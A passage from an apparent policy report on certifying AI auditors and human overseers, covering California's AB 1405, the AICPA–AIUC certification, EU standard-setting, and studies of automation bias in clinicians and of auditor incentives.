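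AB 1405, which sets up California's register of AI auditors, is the clearest example of an allied profession's licence being accepted in place of some requirements. The version that a Senate committee analysed in July 2025 did not treat accountants differently from other auditors. Under the enacted version on CalMatters, licensed accountants must still register, keep records for ten years and protect whistleblowers, but they are "deemed to satisfy" the duties on reporting, independence and competence. In return, they must follow California's accountancy law and the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and their reports must cover the subject matter that the Act requires.

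Under the exemption, accountants are deemed to comply even with professional competence standards that the agency adopts later. If the agency decided in 2030 that bias auditors must pass a practical test, a machine-learning engineer would have to take it, while an accountant could apparently rely on AICPA's general duty of professional competence. California would also depend on a private body for part of its AI auditing rules, because AICPA writes the code and the attestation standards.

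Enforcement also differs for accountants. If the agency finds that one in good standing has broken the Act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The board is a state regulator, so this is not self-policing. But its investigators may know little about testing an AI system, and the Act doesn't specify whether the agency must wait for their report before removing the accountant from the register.

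Accountants defend themselves by arguing that the law already regulates them. An article in the Journal of Accountancy, AICPA's magazine, cites a rigorous licensing regime and duties of objectivity and independence. In CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), the Canadian accountants' institute and AICPA describe the profession as uniquely positioned to provide assurance on AI. The argument is strong on independence, for which accountants have decades of detailed rules, but weak on competence, because an accountancy licence does not show that its holder can tell why a model's scores differ between men and women.

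The legislature could fix the clause by keeping the exemption from the independence and reporting requirements but removing the exemption from the competence requirement. Accountants who can do the work would lose very little from this change.

The amendments that added the exemption also removed a rule that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The enacted Act bars them only during the audit. The change benefits developers who want to hire auditors and auditors who want such jobs. This change, too, has an innocent explanation, because a year's ban might keep engineers out of a field that is short of them. The published drafts don't show who asked for either change, so they aren't enough to complete Carpenter and Moss's test.

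Some of the software industry opposed regulating AI auditors at all. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association, wrote to the Senate against AB 1405. It had earlier told the committee that the auditing field was immature and urged lawmakers to consider tools such as impact assessments, which companies commonly carry out themselves. This position fits developers' interest in light audits, although the association was right that standards were missing. The bill also had supporters with no obvious credential to sell, including Oakland Privacy and the Omidyar Network. Writing for the network, Deb (2026) said that independent experts should check AI against outcomes the state sets.

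### AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company

In October 2026, AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. A listing beside the Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic accounting has arrived* calls the joint offering "SOC 2 plus AIUC-1". In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses how a service company protects its customers' data and systems, using criteria that AICPA writes. AIUC-1 is the startup's standard for AI agents.

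AIUC-1 is a certification for products, but AIUC, which writes the standard, also decides which firms are competent to audit against it. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, AIUC runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The vendor picks the auditor and, since the standard doesn't define an AI agent, has wide discretion over what to have certified. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

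AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to certify carefully, because they would have to pay for losses caused by an agent they should have failed. In an invented example, AIUC earns 40 from certifying an agent and 60 from insuring it, and passing a faulty agent adds 150 to its expected claims. AIUC would then lose 50 by passing the faulty agent. But if the vendor buys only the certificate, AIUC earns 40 and pays no claims. If a reinsurer takes four fifths of the premium and the claims, AIUC still earns 22. A buyer should therefore ask how many certified agents AIUC insures and how much of the risk it keeps. Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, such as a hiring agent rejecting a good applicant without explanation.

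Some features of the scheme discourage lax standards. Schellman (2026) reports that more than 60 security leaders from large companies belong to the consortium behind AIUC-1, and buyers of AI agents have a reason to want strict tests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, contributors also include Stanford, MIT, the research organisation MITRE, and technology firms such as Google Cloud and Cisco. Firms must do more than pay a fee to become approved auditors. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) first received provisional approval, then audited a customer-service platform while AIUC watched. An observed audit tests practical skill better than a multiple-choice exam, although AIUC gains a sales channel each time it approves a firm. Its other auditors include BDO and Grant Thornton.

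The parties in this market are also closely connected. Avani Desai, whose article called for stricter rules on who may assess AI, runs Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved. Fortune (2025) reports that Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC's first funding round. Some agents that AIUC certifies may well use Anthropic's models. These connections don't show that anyone weakened a test, but both should be included in a public declaration of interests.

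AICPA has an interest in the offering because it creates new work for its members and a new use for their licence. The second is less worrying than the clause in AB 1405 because AIUC runs the adversarial tests, while the auditors mainly collect and report evidence, which is much closer to what accountants learn. Volume is the greater danger. In the February 2026 issue of the Journal of Accountancy, accountants warned that high-volume SOC work sold as "fast and easy" may reduce quality and objectivity. The profession deserves credit for publishing the warning in its own magazine, but the firms under that pressure are now adding AI agents to the same service.

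AICPA's standard-setting has the overlap between standard setters and audit firms that Stigler's theory predicts. AICPA's *Accounting standard setters serve the public interest* (2023) interviews Sara Lord, who then chaired the board that writes AICPA's auditing standards and was also chief auditor and a director of RSM US, an audit firm. AICPA argues that the board's work makes audits consistent and thorough. An experienced chief auditor probably writes better auditing standards than an outsider would, but also knows what each new requirement would cost the firm.

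### The European committee

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical standards that support the AI Act, including the draft on human oversight. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten came from civil society.

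Counting members is an imperfect way to measure influence, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes and a consultant may work for a small company or a public agency. But experts in working groups draft the standards, so a group with eight engineers and one consumer advocate will probably write what the engineers find practical.

The draft standard on human oversight has a competency clause only for the people who confirm biometric matches. This is probably because the standard mainly serves Article 14 of the EU AI Act, while the duty to choose competent overseers is in Article 26. The other overseers still need a competence standard. A committee made up mostly of suppliers would be a strange choice to write it, since the lack of one would suit companies that want light duties for those overseers.

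### Safeguards that change the text

Seats should be balanced by what members could earn from the standard, not by the kind of organisation they belong to. The seven-member commission in SB 813's June 2026 version came close to this, with two members from AI businesses, one academic, one person each for civil society and workers, the president of the Board of Accountancy and the Attorney General. The businesses and the accountancy board together held three of the seven votes, so they would have needed another member's support. The enacted law dropped the commission. It requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but lets the agency decide whether to consult consumer and labour groups. Competitors will notice a clause that favours one of them, but they are less likely to object to one that makes every audit easier.

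Where a balanced committee is impossible, a voting rule can help. If 8 of a committee's 12 members could profit from the standard, they can pass anything by simple majority. If each clause also needs the support of at least 2 of the other 4, the majority has to persuade members who would not profit. But 3 of those 4 could then block a sensible clause, so the regulator needs the power to break a deadlock.

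A seat on the committee is of little use to an organisation that can't afford the staff time. A committee that meets two days a month and requires two more days of reading takes 48 working days a year. A large developer can pay for this out of a compliance budget, but a charity with five staff would lose about a fifth of one person's working year. The EU already helps to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in European standard-setting, though they can usually comment but not vote. A scheme for AI auditors should also pay for a technical adviser, since a patients' representative who can't follow an argument about false alarms will have to trust the person making it. The money should come from the government or from a levy on all certificates, and the committee should have no power to withdraw it.

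Publishing comments is easy and common. AICPA, for example, is taking public comments on proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). But comments tend to come from organisations that already had seats, and a committee can take comments without changing anything. It should have to publish its reason for rejecting each substantial objection. It should also publish who proposed each clause and the votes on it, which would supply the kind of evidence that is missing for the accountants' exemption. Members may speak less freely if every vote is public, so the committee could keep its discussions private and publish only the proposals and results.

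The organisation that writes the standard should not sell the exam. If it did, it would have a reason to include whatever its own course teaches and to set the pass mark at a level that enough customers will reach. The UK consortium could deal with this now by agreeing that no founding member will sell the first certificate for, say, five years. The drawback is that the field is small, and BCS and the Chartered Quality Institute may be among the organisations best equipped to run an exam. A milder rule would let any accredited body sell the certificate but have a separate panel write the questions and set the pass mark. Without that panel, rival sellers would compete partly by making the exam easier. The standard's writer also needs anonymous results from every seller to learn which requirements fail to distinguish good auditors from bad ones.

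Review dates matter because AI changes quickly and exemptions tend to last. The June 2026 version of SB 813 required the commission to review its standards at least once a year, but the enacted law requires the agency only to do so "regularly". A fixed deadline is better, though frequent reviews favour organisations that can afford to attend them. The committee could review technical annexes every year and the core standard every three years, and let any exemption for a named profession expire at the three-year review unless there is evidence to renew it. For the accountants' clause, that evidence could be a comparison of how many planted faults accountants and other registered auditors find in the same test files.

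## Testing whether certified overseers catch more errors

Suppose a hospital plants errors in its scan-reading software, and doctors certified as overseers catch 80 per cent of them while uncertified doctors catch 60 per cent. The certified doctors may catch more because better doctors are more likely to apply and pass, because they learned from the course they took beforehand, or because they take more care when they have a certificate to lose.

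How much a hospital gains from certification depends on whether it hires certified doctors or certifies its own. Suppose certified doctors score 20 points higher than uncertified ones, and that 12 of those points existed before anyone enrolled, the course added 5 and accountability added 3. A hospital that hires certified doctors from outside gets all 20 points. One that certifies the doctors it already employs gets only 8, because it still has the same people. A study that reports only the 20-point total could persuade the second hospital to pay for a larger benefit than it will get.

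### How to tell selection from training

The simplest way to measure selection effects is to test every applicant on planted errors before the course starts. To measure the course's effect, researchers can randomly assign half of the applicants to take it now and the other half to take it in six months, and compare the two groups before the second group starts.

The effect of accountability is harder to isolate, but researchers can compare doctors who score just above and just below the pass mark. If the pass mark is 56 out of 80, doctors who score 55 and 57 have nearly the same ability and preparation. If those who passed later catch more errors at work, holding the certificate is the most likely cause. The comparison only works if doctors who fail keep overseeing the software for a while, which they can do under a voluntary scheme but not if a licence is required.

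To measure the effect of a whole certification policy, a hospital group could randomly choose which departments have to certify their overseers. The researchers would then have to count the results of every overseer in those departments, including those who failed, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection bias.

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing how many errors certified and uncertified AI overseers catch. Researchers have instead studied people with different qualifications, people who have had AI training, and different ways of presenting the AI's advice.

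### A wound-care certificate and wrong advice

The closest thing to a test of certification comes from German hospitals. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) asked 210 doctors and nurses to look for maceration, the softening of skin by long contact with fluid, in photographs of chronic wounds. Participants judged six photographs alone and then six with a recommendation from an AI system. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and participants had not been warned that this could happen. People with certified wound-care training accepted 29.1 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and the others accepted 45.8 per cent. After adjustment for profession, sex, age, opinion of the system and accuracy without it, the gap was 12.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.5 to 19.6).

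The training was about wounds, so the result supports testing overseers' knowledge of their field but is not evidence about a course on AI. The training was also not randomly assigned, and nurses who sought it out may already have been more careful. Six photographs are too few to adjust for that properly, since someone who is right 75 per cent of the time could easily get anywhere from three to six right. The researchers also counted only wrong advice that people accepted, so a nurse who rejected every recommendation would have had a perfect score.

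In a later study from the same group, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) tested 481 health professionals on 30 photographs without AI help. Those with a relevant qualification, either in dermatology or as certified wound nurses, were right 85 per cent of the time, against 73.2 per cent for the rest. Years of work made no significant difference once the analysis controlled for qualification and self-confidence.

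Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, tested 223 doctors and nurses who received AI advice. The odds of a right decision were 10 times higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, and 1.4 times higher with a relevant qualification than without one. For someone with an even chance of being right, the first effect would raise that chance to 91 per cent and the second to 58 per cent. On these figures, a hospital choosing between a better system and better-qualified staff would buy the better system first. Longer experience was associated with higher accuracy this time, so the evidence on years of work is mixed. The 2024 and 2026 designs are so alike that the studies may share participants, and it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation of each other.

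### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on expertise, by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Since all the groups did about equally well with good advice, the difference lies in how they handled bad advice. (This 45.5 per cent has nothing to do with the identical figure from the knee MRI study.)

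Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the teaching decisions of tutors with those of people hired through the survey platform Prolific. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the Prolific workers 75.5 per cent. The tutors' advantage was not significant when the AI showed only its reasoning.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each judged four real cases for autism, two of them with software that highlighted behaviours in the notes and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right, while those who had finished training were right 67 per cent of the time. The published percentages imply that the trainees' result comes from only about four decisions, so it is weak evidence.

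The table converts these results to one measure, the share of decisions that people got wrong when the AI was wrong.

| Source | Less expert group | More expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 80% | 55% |
| Kücking and colleagues, wounds (2024) | 46% | 29% |
| *AI Knows Best?*, tutoring | 76% | 66% |
| Leroy and colleagues, autism | 100% | 33% |

Expertise helps in every row, but the experts still follow a lot of bad advice. Two other medical studies also suggest that expertise helps. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, found that wrong AI feedback cut accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, found a much larger protective effect of seniority, but it had only 20 radiology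 residents and used written case descriptions instead of images.

In the autism study, fully trained clinicians were also less likely than trainees to agree with the software when it was right (56 per cent against 69 per cent). This is a problem for certifying only experts, because those who resist bad advice may also resist good advice.

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten people as they read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 news report, gives the results. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 per cent alone but 39 per cent with the tool. Readers also looked at those images less often and for slightly shorter periods when using the tool, which may partly explain the drop. A test for overseers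 that plants only false alerts would miss this failure, because the dangerous error was a missing alert.

### What trials of AI training have tested

Most randomised trials of doctors who have had AI training do not test the training itself, so they are not direct evidence about a certificate. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for one such trial in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. About 70 per cent of participants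 consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

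Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors. But every participant had the training, so we can't tell from the trial whether untrained doctors would have lost the same 14 points or many more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, has the same limitation because the researchers trained everyone before randomising them.

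In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) randomised training, but their participants were 60 members of the public with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their value in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Halfway through, they all watched a short video on AI literacy. Then 28 of them watched a second video with general advice on prompting, while the other 32 watched one on how models tend to agree with their users and techniques for preventing it.

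Compared with the general advice, the targeted training cut by about three quarters the odds that the assistant would repeat a user's wrong items in the same positions. The final rankings were no more accurate, however. A good first ranking predicted a good final one, which is another reason to examine field knowledge. The trial compared two short videos, so a longer course with practice and feedback might still improve accuracy.

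Simply warning people that an AI can err may reduce their mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, people sorted images by whether dark or light cells predominated, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. While they had its help, people who had been warned got 32 per cent of those images wrong, against 35 per cent for those who had not. People with no AI got 4 per cent wrong. In a second phase, meant to show what people had picked up from the AI, the error rates were 15 per cent with the warning and 24 per cent without. The warning seems to have reduced the errors people picked up from the AI much more than it improved their decisions while using it, which are the decisions an overseer's certificate is meant to cover.

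Surveys of people at work are even harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* studied nurses at one Romanian hospital. Nurses with earlier training in AI governance were more likely to follow the correct procedure, but the link weakened once the researchers controlled for knowledge of AI law. The training may have done nothing, if nurses who already knew more happened to have taken it. Or it may have worked by giving nurses that knowledge, in which case controlling for knowledge removes the training's effect. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

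None of these trials retested people months later, so they offer no evidence about refresher training or how often an overseer should recertify. Daily practice may not be a substitute for refreshers. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a set of 2026 experiments, found that doctors, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A certification body could test refreshers cheaply by giving one to a random half of its certificate holders after six months, then testing all of them on the same planted errors after twelve months.

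### The objection that oversight fails anyway

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that the evidence does not support rules requiring human oversight, because people cannot do what the rules ask of them. He said these rules make things worse by making faulty systems seem legitimate and shifting blame to the people overseeing them. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green's work among the studies showing that oversight often becomes "procedural rather than substantive". On this account, a certificate would be one more procedure that gives false reassurance. Green proposed requiring institutions to prove that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

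Much of the evidence above supports Green's view. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was incorrect, and doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors.

The reply is that these people failed at badly designed tasks. Gaube and colleagues and *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 review of AI in healthcare, both treat the overseer's skill as one of several conditions for good oversight, which also include time and authority.

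The part about design has good experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors, all with AI training, diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a score that averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If all three rating models share a blind spot with ChatGPT, however, the traffic light will show green on a wrong answer.

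In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether statements were true with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker, in cases where the model was unsure. Some kinds of help raised accuracy most when the model was right but lowered it most when the model was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing people only the evidence the model had found, alongside ordinary search results, raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the model was right. When the model was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 per cent, about the same as the 61.5 per cent without help.

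Hiring experiments fit this pattern. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI-based preselection of applicants, found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions, and that organisational and technical design influence automation bias. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that recruiters did better with ratings on several factors than with a single overall score. Reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. This is mild evidence that certification may not work through accountability, though a reminder on a screen is a much weaker incentive than the prospect of losing a credential.

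The reply has less support on time and authority. In experiments on time pressure, some hurried people relied on automation more and others less. *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* tested 28 pathology specialists and counted only cases where someone had the right answer and abandoned it after seeing the AI's advice. No trial described here varied how much authority participants had. Participants could reject the advice without writing to a department head, so the trials measure whether people notice errors but reveal little about whether they would act on them at work.

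Green is right that naming or certifying an overseer is no evidence that oversight works. But the trials don't establish the stronger claim that oversight fails whatever the training, because those with doctors had no untrained group. A better trial would randomly divide 200 doctors into four groups, with or without training and with or without accuracy cues on the screen. If doctors caught 40 per cent of planted errors with neither, 45 with training alone, 60 with cues alone and 75 with both, training would add 5 percentage points without cues and 15 with them. A hospital would then know to add the cues before paying for certificates.

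### Counting every error that remains

Automation bias is only part of how an overseer affects the number of errors. In the knee MRI study, *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), 40 clinicians raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent with the AI's help, despite this bias. That cut errors from 128 to 36 per 1,000 diagnoses. The researchers attributed 45.5 per cent of the remaining errors, or about 16 of the 36, to automation bias. Their remedy was to suppress the AI's opinion where it was most likely to mislead, which again changes the task rather than the overseer.

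The opposite can also happen, as with the doctor in the earlier example who rejected 30 right answers in 100 scans. It happens more easily when the system is rarely wrong. For example, a hypothetical system might err in 50 of 1,000 cases.

| | No overseer | Restrained overseer | Sceptical overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Right outputs overturned, of 950 | 0 | 19 | 57 |
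| Errors left | 50 | 49 | 77 |

The sceptical overseer catches 50 per cent more errors than the restrained one but leaves 28 more in the final results. The restrained overseer leaves only one fewer error than the machine does alone. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so overturning an extra 1 per cent of the right ones cancels out catching an extra 19 per cent of the wrong ones.

People overseeing an AI can make more errors than the AI would alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a November experiment in which the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. If every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, they made about 361 errors per 1,000 trials, compared with 250 for the AI alone.

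Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from the readiness to override. It measures ability as

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs caught) − z(share of right outputs overturned)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The restrained overseer caught 40 per cent and overturned 2 per cent, which gives a d′ of 1.80. The sceptical one caught 60 per cent and overturned 6 per cent, which gives 1.81. They are equally good judges, and the second is simply quicker to say no.

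The interface changes in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* made participants more trusting without making them noticeably better at spotting errors. Participants overrode 43.8 per cent of wrong advice and 32.2 per cent of right advice in one condition, and 35.4 and 22.6 per cent in another. Training could easily make people less trusting without making them better at spotting errors, and this would look like a success in a study that reported only how much bad advice they rejected.

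### Scoring a seeded-fault test

A seeded-fault test usually contains far more faults than real work does, to save the candidate's time, and this can rank candidates wrongly. Suppose half of 100 test cases are wrong. A restrained overseer who catches 20 of them and overturns 1 right output leaves 31 errors, while a sceptical one who catches 30 and overturns 3 leaves 23. At the same rates, the restrained overseer would leave fewer errors at work, where 1 case in 20 is wrong.

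The examiner should therefore record the two rates separately and apply them to the error rate the overseer will meet in practice. That error rate falls as systems improve. If a new version of the software is wrong in only 10 cases in 1,000, the restrained overseer catches 4 of those errors but overturns about 20 correct answers, leaving about 26 errors where the software alone would have left 10. A doctor whose review slightly reduced errors last year could now increase them, with no loss of skill, unless the hospital tells the doctor to override only in much clearer cases.

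For the system with 50 errors, the sceptical overseer is the better choice if a missed error does more than 3.8 times as much damage as a wrongful override. A certification body can't know that ratio for every hospital, so printing both rates on the certificate is more useful than combining them into one score.

Measuring how often a candidate wrongly overrides the AI takes many cases in which the AI is right. If the test has 50 such scans and allows one wrongful override, a candidate who overturns 6 per cent of correct outputs still passes 19 per cent of the time, and one who overturns 2 per cent fails 26 per cent of the time. With 300 such scans and a limit of 11, those chances fall to about 5 and 2 per cent, but at a minute per scan the test takes five hours, not counting any scans with AI errors.

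A hospital can collect the same information from daily work. In 1,000 cases, the restrained overseer overrides 39 outputs and the sceptical one overrides 87. A second doctor who reviews only those overrides would find that the restrained overseer was wrong in 19 of them and the sceptical one in 57. This review doesn't cover the errors that an overseer let through, so the hospital still needs planted faults to measure those.

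## Testing whether certified auditors produce better audits

A hospital can plant faults to see which ones its overseers miss, but an auditor usually looks for faults that nobody has planted or counted, so the quality of an audit is much harder to judge. A better audit of a recruitment tool reports more of the tool's real faults and fewer false ones. Client satisfaction is a poor measure of quality because some clients only want a clean report.

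An auditor has to find faults and then report them, and competence mostly affects the finding. Suppose a tool has ten faults, and an auditor finds five and reports two. If training lets the auditor find eight, and the auditor still reports the same share, the report will contain about three. If the auditor instead gets no training but has good reason to report nine in ten of the faults found, the report will contain four or five. With both changes, it will contain about seven. In this invented case, training adds about one reported fault when the auditor withholds most findings and nearly three when the auditor reports most of them.

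Researchers have not yet compared the work of certified and uncertified AI auditors. The closest direct evidence comes from the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools. These audits reveal many faults in auditors' work, but not whether better-qualified auditors make fewer of them. The best evidence on the effects of competence and pay comes from other fields.

### What training does for factory auditors

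Clothing and electronics brands pay for audits of their suppliers' factories to check for violations such as child labour, underpaid workers and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits that one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories don't distort the results. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

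| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The best-trained team member has taken one more of the firm's skills courses | 0.14 more |
| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | Not significant |
| More of the team has trained on a particular scheme's rules | Not significant |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
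| The supplier or its agent pays instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |

The courses that made a difference taught practical skills, such as spotting payrolls manipulated to hide low wages. Training on the rules of a scheme such as SA8000, a standard for working conditions, made no detectable difference. Training auditors is not the same as certifying them, but these results give reason for concern about certificates for AI auditors that mainly test knowledge of a management standard.

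The published coefficients also imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the firm reported roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. The gains shrank with time and stopped at around nine years. This supports asking AI auditors for some experience, but not a great deal.

Short and colleagues counted reported violations but had no independent record of how many there were, a weakness that matters for any similar study of AI auditors. Some scholars of government inspection think new inspectors cite every trivial breach because they lack the confidence to judge which ones are serious, so a worse inspector can report more violations. Training may also look more effective than it is if diligent auditors take more courses.

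### More years of study for accountants

American accounting provides a test of what happens when a profession raises its entry requirements. A licence to audit public companies used to require an exam and 120 semester hours of college study, usually four years. Florida raised the study requirement to 150 hours in 1983, and the rest of the country followed over the next three decades. The profession's leaders expected the change to attract better candidates and improve audits.

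*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) used the staggered dates to compare universities before and after the change. The number of first-time candidates fell by 15 per cent. The rule discouraged both weak candidates, who failed all four parts in one sitting, and strong ones, who passed all four. An extra year of study is expensive for able people, who could be earning a good salary elsewhere.

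Barrios then followed the careers of more than 23,000 accountants through their online CVs. Those who qualified under the new rule did not get promoted faster, reach partner sooner or stay longer at their firms. They were no more likely to remain in public accounting, and the job descriptions they wrote were no better.

Promotion is an indirect measure of audit quality, and people choose what to put in their CVs. However, Barrios found that the career measures were related to audit outcomes across states and differed between accountants with and without master's degrees. A more important limit is that the exam did not change. The study is evidence against adding hours of general study, which candidates could often spend on any subject, but it does not show whether a harder practical exam would help. There is similar reason to doubt the value of PECB's 300 hours of auditing, which need not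 involve AI.

### Certified auditors who reported false readings

The effect of auditors' incentives has been tested much more cleanly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire a private firm every year to measure their emissions. The auditors were well qualified on paper. Each team of four needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience in environmental management. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could decertify a team that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

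Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent technicians from independent bodies to repeat auditors' measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. At plants under the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7 per cent of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the technicians found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

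The auditors' particle readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at textile plants, which made up most of the plants studied. Some auditors probably did not take all the samples.

For two years, the researchers ran a different system at about half of the 473 plants, which they chose at random. It had four parts:

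- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, although their certification was the same under both. The plants under the new system then cut their emissions, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

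The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them together, except for the accuracy pay, which came a year later. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Higher pay alone would leave auditors free to take money from the plant as well, and back-checks would do less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Money raised for the study funded the pool, so the experiment doesn't show that plants would willingly pay into one.

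Duflo and colleagues also did not vary the auditors' competence. Every auditor in Gujarat already had the skill to take a reading, so the experiment can't show how much competence matters. It does show that certification and a threat of losing it were not enough to make auditors use that skill honestly.

The factory study points to a smaller effect of who pays than in Gujarat. Auditors reported 0.6 fewer violations when the supplier paid, about as many as four training courses added. The effect was likely smaller in part because brands seem to have chosen the audit firm in most of the factory cases, even when the supplier paid, whereas in Gujarat the plant both chose and paid the auditor. If that explanation is right, a scheme for AI auditors should give more weight to who picks the auditor than to who pays.

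### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), rules out auditors who work for the employer or the tool's vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. When the city was drafting its rules, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comment on Local Law 144 or 2021 Proposed Rules* asked for standards for auditors.

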